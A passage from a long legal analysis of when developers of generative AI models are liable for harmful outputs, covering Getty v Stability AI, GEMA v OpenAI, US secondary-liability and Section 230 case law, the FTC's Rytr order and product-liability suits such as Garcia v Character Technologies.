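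But the judge found that Stability had enough control over the downloaded copies as well. From version 2.0 onwards, it had decided which images to train on and which filters to apply to them. It was responsible for the resulting weights, and it had written the code that people downloaded with them and ran at home. These decisions still affected the output after Stability could no longer monitor the copy. Publishing the model therefore did more than create the technical conditions for someone else to use a mark, and the judge rejected the comparison with Google, eBay and Amazon.

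The judge looked at who controlled the model when it was trained and released, as Dries Buytaert does when he assigns responsibility for open models. The images in the case came from Stability's own versions of the model, so she did not have to decide a case in which someone else's fine-tuning produced the disputed feature.

Stability's terms of use did not help it either. DreamStudio's terms made users "solely responsible" for their prompts and the images they generated, and the licence for version 2.0 made them accountable for the output. Stability argued that users would therefore understand the images to be their own doing. The judge doubted that the average user would read and remember such terms in detail. Even if they did, she wrote, that would not mean Stability actually had no control over the images.

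### What Getty won

The judge described her findings in Getty's favour as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced at least one watermark for a user in the United Kingdom, and did so only for the older ones.

| Version | How people obtained it | Result of the trade mark claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Download from CompVis's pages | Stability not directly liable |
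| 1.1 to 1.4 | Stability's API; DreamStudio (1.4 only) | iStock marks infringed |
| 1.5 | Download from Runway's page | No longer part of the case |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Download from Stability's pages; API; DreamStudio | Getty Images marks infringed |
| SDXL and 1.6 | Stability's services; download (SDXL only) | No evidence of a watermark in the UK |

These successes depended on a handful of examples. The clearest Getty watermark from an ordinary user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden and seemed to read "imaiges". The extra letter meant it was not identical to Getty's mark, but it was similar enough to infringe. Every watermark was different, and nobody could estimate how often legible ones appeared. The judge therefore rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation. She also refused additional damages because she could not find that the infringement had been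 widespread or had continued after version 2.

In a trade mark case, the court considers what the average consumer would take the mark to mean. That question would not arise in the neighbour's case, because a fake of her harms her whatever people believe about its commercial origin. In October 2022, a user wrote to Getty that one prompt put an iStock watermark on well over half of the images. He asked whether he could legally use them and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. The judge treated this as evidence that people might suspect a connection between the two companies.

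### When the user wants the image

The main difference between intimate fakes and the watermarks is that users ask for the fakes. Getty had agreed in 2023 not to rely on images from prompts that contained its trade marks, so the judge never had to decide who is responsible when a user types "Getty Images" and gets an image bearing that name.

She did comment on deliberate misuse, because Stability brought it up. Getty had wanted to refer to AI-generated child sexual abuse material at the trial, and went to the Court of Appeal when the judge excluded the subject. There, its barrister said that the users who prompt the model for such material commit the offence, and that Getty was not accusing Stability of a crime. Stability now quoted this against Getty, arguing that if users are responsible for abuse images, they must also be responsible for watermarks that result from harmless prompts.

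The judge accepted that users choose their prompts and bear criminal responsibility for abuse images. She did not accept the same reasoning for watermarks, because they can appear when users are not trying to produce them. She added that whether the average consumer feels responsible for an image may depend on whether he deliberately tried to generate it.

A developer could quote this passage effectively against the neighbour. The customer in the example chose her photograph, asked for a nude and received one. He could not plausibly blame the developer for an unexpected result.

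The neighbour could use other parts of the judgment. Farid's remark about dogs also applies to naked bodies, since a model without suitable training images would not have given the customer a convincing one. Who supplied those images would be a question of fact. If the company's own training data had taught the model about nudity, the judge's reasoning would support the view that the company had some control over the result. The same reasoning would support the company if it had removed such images and the stranger had put them back by fine-tuning. Even if the company had some control, the neighbour would still have to prove the rest of her negligence claim.

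Getty announced that the court had rejected Stability's attempt to hold the user responsible (Tobitt, 2025). This was broader than the actual ruling, because the judge rejected that argument for watermarks that users did not want but did not extend the finding to images they did want.

### Why the copyright claim failed

The remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing infringing goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Training Stable Diffusion involved downloading and storing Getty's photographs. Getty argued that this would have infringed copyright if done in the United Kingdom, so the model was an infringing copy and was imported whenever someone there downloaded it.

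The judge accepted much of Getty's argument. She rejected Stability's claim that an "article" had to be a physical object and held that an electronic file could be one, because authors would otherwise have no protection when people deal in electronic copies. She would also have treated a download as an import. Getty's claim failed because, in her view, an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data, but Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs.

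Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion's weights had stored the training images. Professor Brox compared file sizes to explain why the model could not have stored them. The images listed in LAION-5B take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of version 1 take up 3.44 gigabytes, less than one byte for each of the 5.85 billion entries. The experts agreed that models can memorise individual images, but there was no evidence that this had happened to any of the photographs in the case.

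DreamStudio would have escaped the copyright claim in any event, because it ran on servers abroad and no copy of the model ever reached the user. Only the published versions were at risk. Hosting would therefore have been the safer choice for this kind of copyright claim, although it weakened Stability's position on trade marks by giving the company more control. Lewis Silkin points out that a different decision could have made any generative model trained on unlicensed works infringing when someone downloads it in the United Kingdom.

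The judge did not decide whether the training was lawful. She noted that Getty might still pursue the matter in the country where the training took place. A group of artists is already suing Stability in the United States.

### The appeal

On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal against the copyright ruling, because reasonable lawyers might disagree about what "infringing copy" means and no court had considered the question for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark ruling because, in her view, the company was mainly attacking findings of fact that the evidence supported. By then Stability had retired all the models concerned.

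Stability's only remaining option was to ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission to appeal, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in 2026, reported that Getty would argue its appeal that week. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Getty's appeal concerns copyright, so its outcome won't change the findings about control. If Getty wins, every download of a model's weights in the United Kingdom could count as an import, which would give developers who publish weights a new reason to check whose pictures they trained on.

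### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich rejected a similar defence from OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued the company over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word when users asked for them. The court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright (Mills & Reeve, *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright*, 2025).

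OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for these answers because they had written the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible instead, because the prompts were simple and the lyrics came from the model. OpenAI had also selected the training data, trained the models and run them, and it was responsible for the models memorising the lyrics. The ruling was open to appeal.

Both courts gave much the same reason for focusing on the developer rather than the user: the developer had determined what the model learned. They disagreed on whether a model can contain a copy, but they also had different evidence. The Munich court found that the model contained the lyrics because it could reproduce them, whereas Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored any of its photographs.

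The German ruling goes further than the English one in one respect, because it held OpenAI responsible even though users who ask ChatGPT for song lyrics intend to get them. But asking for lyrics is innocent, and a court might take a different view of a user who sets out to hurt somebody. OpenAI was also running the model on its own computers, where it could have checked each answer before sending it.

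The same is true of Google's Gemini, which is at issue in a case before the European Union's highest court. An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though such opinions do not bind the judges. The London judgment did cover downloaded copies, but only for a defect that nobody wanted. The neighbour's complaint is harder than either case because the customer wanted the picture and a modified copy outside the developer's control produced it.

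## When does US law hold the supplier of a general tool liable for its users?

American courts have long dealt with cases in which customers got exactly what they wanted and the supplier said it had only provided the means. They have mostly decided these cases by asking what the supplier intended. In London, by contrast, Stability lost the argument about control largely because no user had wanted the watermarks.

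In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa traces this approach in copyright law to a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company made the film without permission from the novel's publisher and sold it to dealers, and theatres showed it to paying audiences. The Court held Kalem liable for those showings because it had advertised the film for that purpose. The Court contrasted Kalem with a seller of liquor who merely supposes that a buyer will break the law.

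### Video recorders and file-sharing

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, arguing that Sony had supplied the means for people to infringe copyright by taping television programmes. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had such uses. Some copyright owners, including the children's presenter Mr Rogers, testified that they were happy for people to tape their programmes and watch them later. The Court considered such taping fair use, an exception that allows some copying, even when the copyright owner had not given permission. The vote was 5 to 4, and Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted 5 to 4 against Sony before one of them reconsidered.

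Mostaque's comparison of Stable Diffusion with Photoshop is essentially this rule in everyday language, and almost any general image model would satisfy it. But the rule only stops a court from inferring bad intent from the sale itself. It does not protect a supplier when other evidence shows bad intent.

In *Grokster* (2005), the defendants, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed free software that people used to exchange files directly between their computers, mostly copyrighted music and films. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of the files, and a court order had led it to shut down. Grokster and StreamCast kept no central index, so they could not control the software once someone had downloaded it. A federal appeals court ruled that the Betamax rule protected them. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting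 its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that follow.

The companies had courted Napster's former users and had not tried to develop filters. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters alone would not have made the companies liable. This somewhat reassures developers of open-weight models, since users can remove their filters anyway. But *Grokster* also shows that a supplier can be liable for software it no longer controls.

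### Aiding and abetting

The neighbour would rely on the general law of aiding and abetting, because her main complaint is not about copyright. That law requires knowing and substantial help with somebody else's wrong. Judges often start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a doctor who had surprised him during a break-in at the doctor's house. The court also held the burglar's partner liable for the death. She had not gone on the burglaries, but for years she had kept the accounts and helped sell the stolen goods.

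The Supreme Court applied these principles to online platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. *Will Section 230 Protect AI Chatbots?* (Coyer, 2023) describes the case as one of two victories for the technology companies. In 2017, a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their sites, had removed too little of its material, and had recommended it to users.

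The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user. Their algorithms matched posts with users regardless of content, and the companies had no close connection to the attack. Failing to stop a wrongdoer is seldom enough for liability unless the law imposes a duty to act. But the Court left room for liability where a supplier provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group is culpable.

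*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) involved a chain more like the one between the company and the neighbour. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that had reached its drug cartels. It alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns illegally to traffickers, but kept supplying those dealers and imposed no controls on how dealers sold guns. Mexico also alleged that the manufacturers had designed pistols with Spanish names and Mexican imagery to appeal to cartels.

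The Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not directly to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped bring about. The pistols could appeal to law-abiding buyers too. A merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse his goods. The Court contrasted the manufacturers' conduct with a 1943 case in which a drug company had sent a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have used lawfully and had encouraged him to buy more.

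AI developers should not rely too heavily on the gun case. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, including most negligence claims. Congress has given AI developers no comparable protection, so the neighbour could still sue for negligence without proving aiding and abetting.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

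Until 2026, lower courts also held a supplier liable for its users' copyright infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, under this rule. In two years they had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in that time, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars.

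On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the decision in effect confines contributory infringement to the theories in *Sony* and *Grokster*. The supplier must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the supplier "induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored to that infringement". A supplier induces infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, and a service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither applied to Cox, because it had sent its customers warnings and internet access has many lawful uses.

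All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority's test was too narrow. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate basis for liability and allowed courts to infer intent when a supplier goes ahead despite being substantially certain of the result. She still found no proof that Cox had meant to help anyone infringe. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony could not know what a buyer did with a video recorder, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it when it learns what they are doing.

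Hosted access and a download differ in the same way. The company in the example deals continually with its hosted customers but has no relationship with the stranger who downloaded the free file. Under *Cox*, this difference matters little for contributory infringement, because even knowing that a particular customer infringes isn't enough to make the supplier liable.

The Supreme Court in *Cox* did not rule on vicarious liability, which applies to a supplier that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Someone who gives away a model's weights usually has neither the profit nor the ability to supervise. A hosted service can supervise its customers, but the appeals court in *Cox* held that a flat monthly fee was not a direct profit from infringement. A service that charges for each picture might face a greater risk of liability.

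### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI in California, along with DeviantArt, a website for artists, and Midjourney, which sells access to its own image model. Judge William Orrick largely granted the companies' motions to dismiss that October, according to his 12 August 2024 ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. By then the artists had filed a longer complaint that added Runway as a defendant and accused Stability of inducing infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion to others.

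Stability replied that this was really a claim of direct infringement. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that, according to the judge, which kind of claim it is depends on how the model operates and what people outside Stability do with it. He left the question for summary judgment, a later stage when a judge examines the evidence and decides whether anything is left for trial.

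At this early stage, the judge had to accept the artists' factual allegations if they were plausible. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of its training images, so that ordinary use of the model reproduced protected parts of their work. If so, the infringement did not depend on a few dishonest users. In a passage of the order quoted by Artnet News, the judge found it plausible that the model was "created to facilitate that infringement by design".

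To support this argument, the artists cited Mostaque's statement that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them, according to extracts published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website about AI litigation. They could present the statement both as an admission about what the file contained and as an advertisement of what users could do with it. Stability objected that the artists were making too much of an isolated word. The artists also cited research in which models had reproduced some of their training images.

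Mostaque's statement cannot be literally true, because the file is too small to hold so many pictures, as Stability's own expert explained in the London case. But even a technically inaccurate boast by a chief executive can make an allegation plausible, and the artists needed only a plausible allegation in 2024.

The Copyright Alliance's *Top Takeaways from Order in the Andersen v. Stability AI Copyright Case* concludes that comparisons with the Betamax video recorder will have little influence. The Alliance represents copyright owners, and it infers a lot from a preliminary ruling. But the artists do have a real distinction, because a new Betamax contained no films, while they say that Stable Diffusion already contains their pictures when it is supplied.

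The artists made similar claims against Runway over version 1.5, which Runway had published on its own Hugging Face page. They alleged that Runway had trained that version on their work, that the model was itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it induced others to infringe. These claims also went ahead. In 2022 Runway publicly insisted that Stability had only donated computing power, which makes it harder for Runway to say now that somebody else was responsible for version 1.5.

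The case has moved slowly since. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, the artists complained that Stability had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files, with no guide to what was in them. Stability replied that it kept the data that way. The artists also said they had trouble finding a machine learning expert willing to testify. Under an order of 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 on summary judgment and on whether the artists may represent a wider class. There is no trial date. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that copyright claims remain against all four companies.

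*Cox* probably weakens the inducement claim. The judge's phrase about facilitating infringement "by design" resembles *Cox*'s idea of a service tailored to infringement, but a service is tailored in that sense only if it has no substantial lawful use. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a dog on a beach and gets a picture that resembles nobody's work has presumably used it lawfully. The artists can answer that no use is lawful if the weights contain their pictures and every output draws on them. If they prove that the weights contain their pictures, though, they will hardly need the inducement claim, because distributing the weights would be direct infringement.

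If they can't prove it, they will need evidence that Stability took specific steps to encourage users to infringe. Mostaque's remark is some evidence of this, but he was describing an ability, not inviting anyone to copy a particular artist. Showing that Stability knew about infringing images, or could have filtered them, would no longer help much. *Cox* does not affect the separate claim that the companies themselves infringed copyright by copying pictures to train their models.

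Other courts may rule on the point first. Film and television companies have sued Midjourney, which argues that *Cox* defeats their contributory infringement claim because there is no evidence that it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes early rulings in cases against the chip-maker Nvidia and the social network X. Those rulings came at a stage when judges take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so they show little about how much evidence a plaintiff will eventually need.

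A newer suit also tests the liability of distribution platforms. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Hugging Face along with Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 pictures. The other three defendants asked the court in October to dismiss the claims (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

### Can Section 230 protect a model?

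Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a social network over what its users post. As quoted by Reason, it bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, so it does not protect Stability from the artists' claims. Most of the neighbour's claims are of a kind it covers.

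The word "another" makes this protection difficult for AI companies to claim, because it limits the protection to information that someone else provided. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so a website and its user can both be responsible. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to give preferences about flatmates. But the site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open text box. The court said that providing "neutral tools" does not make a website the developer of what people create with them.

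Developers who call a model a neutral tool would need a court to treat the model like that empty box. The comparison is a poor fit for the fake of the neighbour, because the customer supplies only her face and a short instruction, and the model draws the body. During argument in a 2023 case about Google, Justice Gorsuch said that AI now generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and would not have protection. His remark, reported in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, was not a ruling.

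Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that a company's claim to immunity depends on how its system works. The claim is good for a program that quotes a passage from someone else's website, much as a search engine does. It is much weaker for a model that composes a false accusation from patterns in its training data, and many systems fall in between. They opposed blanket immunity but warned that a company without immunity isn't automatically liable. The victim still has to prove every element of defamation or any other wrong alleged, and rules about knowledge and intent are hard to apply to a computer program.

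The rulings since then mostly concern advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, in March 2026, a court refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims. In a similar case the same month, Meta kept its Section 230 protection because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread the advertisements. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* adds a 2024 ruling that X did not lose protection by using generative AI to moderate users' posts. Courts therefore seem to distinguish AI that helps write harmful content from AI that only sorts it. None of these cases concerned a company whose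 model had produced an intimate image.

A developer that publishes a model faces further problems in invoking Section 230. The law protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service", which broadly means a service that gives many people access to a server. A file that runs on somebody's home computer hardly fits that description. The weights are also the developer's own work, so a claim that the developer published a dangerous file would not concern information from someone else.

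Hugging Face has a stronger claim to protection from liability when it only stores a model that a stranger modified, because the stranger supplied the file. Its claim is weaker for the applications called Spaces, where a model running on its own infrastructure generates the image. The developer could not claim this protection for a model it trained and uploaded itself, even if the site hosting the file escapes liability.

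### The FTC and Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, tried a theory in 2024 that did not require proof of intent. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant through its website, and one feature produced customer reviews and testimonials from very little input. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC considered fake reviews the feature's "likely only use".

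The FTC accused Rytr of providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and of engaging in an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order barred it from offering any service for generating reviews.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson wrote that under the theory, makers of pencils, smartphones or billboards would also be liable, and that it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". He became chairman under President Trump, who directed the FTC in his AI Action Plan to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported.

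The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognised at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for providing the means of deception: it wrote deceptive marketing material for others to use, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the particular customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr's feature could help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one.

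The lack of any published fake review seriously weakens the original case against Rytr. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because the 2024 order concerned only one feature of the writing assistant, and that feature had a narrow purpose. The reversal also had more to do with a change of government than with new facts, and a later commission could return to the earlier view. Even the order that cleared Rytr kept "reason to know" as a basis for liability, which is easier to prove than the intent required in *Cox*.

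Rytr was a hosted service with records of its subscribers' reviews, so the FTC could count them. The company in the example would have similar records for its paying customers, but all it would know about the stranger is that somebody had downloaded the file. The "reason to know" test is therefore easier to apply to hosted access. In any case, the neighbour could not sue under that statute, because only the FTC can enforce it, and a fake made to humiliate her might not deceive any consumer.

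### The general model and the undressing app

The copyright tests would apply directly to the neighbour's claim only if she owned the copyright in her photograph, as she probably would if it was a selfie. Otherwise a court could borrow from them, as the Supreme Court borrowed from patent law in the Betamax case. The decisions on aiding and abetting are a closer guide, although state courts may interpret their own law differently. The table shows how each test applies to the company's general model and to the app that the customer used.

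| Test | The company's general model | The undressing app |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses (*Sony*) | Has many, so supplying it does not prove bad intent | Has few, so a court could infer bad intent |
| Inducement (*Grokster*) | Depends on how the company promoted it; a ban in the licence helps | Advertisements for undressing women would be strong evidence |
| Intent (*Cox*) | Knowing about misuse is not enough | Arguably tailored to the wrong, and may also encourage it |
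| Aiding and abetting (*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*) | No link to the customer or his plan | The app-maker takes his money and produces the picture |
| Section 230 | Doubtful for hosted images, and more so for weights | Doubtful, because the app helps create the picture |

The supplier of the general model is less likely to be held liable because its purpose is hard to infer from the product. The app's design and advertising reveal its maker's purpose. Each additional lawful use of the general model weakens any such inference about its supplier, even if the model harms more people than a specialised one. A rule based only on the number of victims would also hold the makers of cameras and phones liable, though victims may find the current result perverse.

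The stranger's legal position depends on what his version does. If it draws nudes of imaginary adults, it has plenty of lawful uses. If it removes the clothes from any photograph, the only lawful uses are editing pictures of oneself or of someone who has agreed. A version trained to produce images of one particular woman, and published without her consent, would be harder still to defend. Giving his version away does not necessarily protect him, since Grokster also gave its software away.

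The company could lose its advantage by advertising the model as ideal for undressing people, or by helping the app-maker improve the results after learning what the app was for. It would then be much more like the drug company that kept sending morphine to one doctor than a merchant who knows that some customers are dishonest. Ignoring a warning about the app would be less clear, because in *Taamneh* the Court was reluctant to treat a failure to act as help.

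In 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee who were already suing Elon Musk's AI company added Stability AI as a defendant. They allege that a man turned their pictures into child sexual abuse material with a phone app that "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" (Michigan Public, 2026). Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says Stability knew that a model capable of making explicit fakes of adults could also make them of children. By itself, that kind of general knowledge was not enough to establish liability in *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson*.

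According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs also accuse Stability of releasing the first Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model despite knowing that it had been trained on abuse material. This accusation concerns the company's own choices, so the plaintiffs need not show that Stability meant to help the man with the phone. But Thiel's report on abuse images in LAION-5B appeared more than a year after the release, and the plaintiffs will have to show what Stability knew before then. Stability may also repeat the argument that succeeded in London, that others published the first version, though the American court need not agree. The plaintiffs will first have to prove which model the app used.

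## Is a downloadable model a product in law?

The Tennessee teenagers who added Stability AI to their lawsuit accuse it of defective product design, among other things, according to Michigan Public. Such a claim concerns what the company supplied, so the plaintiffs need not prove that the company meant to help a wrongdoer or, under strict liability, that it was careless. In 2023 Stability's head of public policy asked Congress to rely on "ordinary product liability principles", but it is unclear whether those principles cover a file of weights.

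Strict product liability rules cover only products. People who provide services, such as surgeons and architects, are generally liable for carelessness but not for every bad result, and people who publish information are rarely liable under product law, even when the information is dangerous. Manufacturers face a stricter rule because they know the product best, can make it safer, and can spread the cost of accidents over all their buyers. The first two reasons apply better than the third to a developer that gives its model away, because people who download the model pay nothing toward that cost.

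Whether a model counts as a product matters somewhat less in practice than in theory, because many American states require proof of a reasonable safer design, and that evidence is much like evidence of negligence.

### Books, charts and video games

The best-known American case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had gathered. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. The court considered the printed book a product but not the ideas in it, and feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing.

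The mushroom hunters had pointed to aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products after aircraft crashes. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might also be a product.

A model's weights have something in common with both a reference book and a compass. They record patterns from a large number of pictures or texts, as a reference book records facts, but a computer runs them and nobody reads them, which makes them more like a compass. The output is again a picture or a text, so a court could see the model as a tool or as expression, depending on whether it focuses on how the weights are used or on what they produce.

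Courts have reasoned the same way about games and films. They rejected product claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab someone, and over the rulebooks of Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida trial court held in 2022 that the app of the taxi service Lyft was a product, in a case brought by someone who was hit by a Lyft driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver. The complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed. Courts are split on social media. One Californian judge called Facebook more of a service than a product, while another allowed product claims over particular functions of such platforms.

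### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed most of these cases in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* on 21 May 2025. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, many of them based on films and television series. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

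The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and not a product. At this stage, she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true. Some concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide, and others the app's design. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering to suggest nervousness.

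The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims that arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged design defects made them possible. She also declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

Design and expression are hard to separate here, since a character's stutter is arguably both. They would be easier to separate for the company in the example. The neighbour could complain that the company built a model able to undress a person in a photograph, without objecting to what the fake expresses. But most of the defects that Garcia listed, such as the lack of age checks, belong to an app and have no counterpart in a file of weights. The design choices that stay with a downloaded copy are mainly the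 training data and whatever the developer did to suppress dangerous abilities.

Google's role is closer to that of a developer whose model ends up in somebody else's app. Garcia alleged that Google made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially took part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Google replied that neither condition was met. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) quotes a Google spokesman as saying after the ruling that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

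The judge let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved. By her account, the founders began building the model while they worked at Google, and Google contributed intellectual property and later supplied the computing services the app needed to run. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. Unlike Twitter, which had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, Google had allegedly tailored its services to the founders' company and learned of the dangers from internal research.

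One passage of the ruling favours developers of open models. The judge wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. She compared this to an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs had copied the original manufacturers' labels. A developer of an open model could argue that it, too, merely made something public. However, Google had refused to release the chatbot model in question, so the public technology was presumably a description of how such models work. Someone who downloads weights puts the working part itself into an app. The comparison with a copied label seems weaker in that case, though the model's developer could still say that it took no part in building the app.

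The negligence claim raised a related difficulty about control. In Florida, a person who creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care only if he is in a position to control the risk. The judge found that the defendants met both conditions when they released the app to the public. A developer of open weights would say that it had no control over a stranger's copy, and a plaintiff would answer that it had control when it decided to publish.

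*Garcia* concerned a hosted chatbot, and its holding on what counts as a product does not extend to downloaded weights. The ruling has limited authority even for chatbots. No appeals court reviewed it, because the trial court refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the dispute. The agreement "in principle" covered several similar suits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

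Other plaintiffs have brought similar claims against hosted services. The National Law Review mentions one against OpenAI on behalf of a victim of an April 2025 shooting in Florida. If that case goes ahead, it may matter more to the neighbour than *Garcia* does, because the victim was a bystander, not the chatbot's user. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a case about construction machinery.

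### A claim about the weights themselves

No court appears to have decided yet whether downloadable model weights are a product, but the suit against Stability could produce the first ruling. The suit began in March 2026 against xAI alone and included a claim of strict liability for design defects, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*. The case against xAI resembles *Garcia* because xAI hosts its model. Stability became a defendant in July, over weights that anyone could download.

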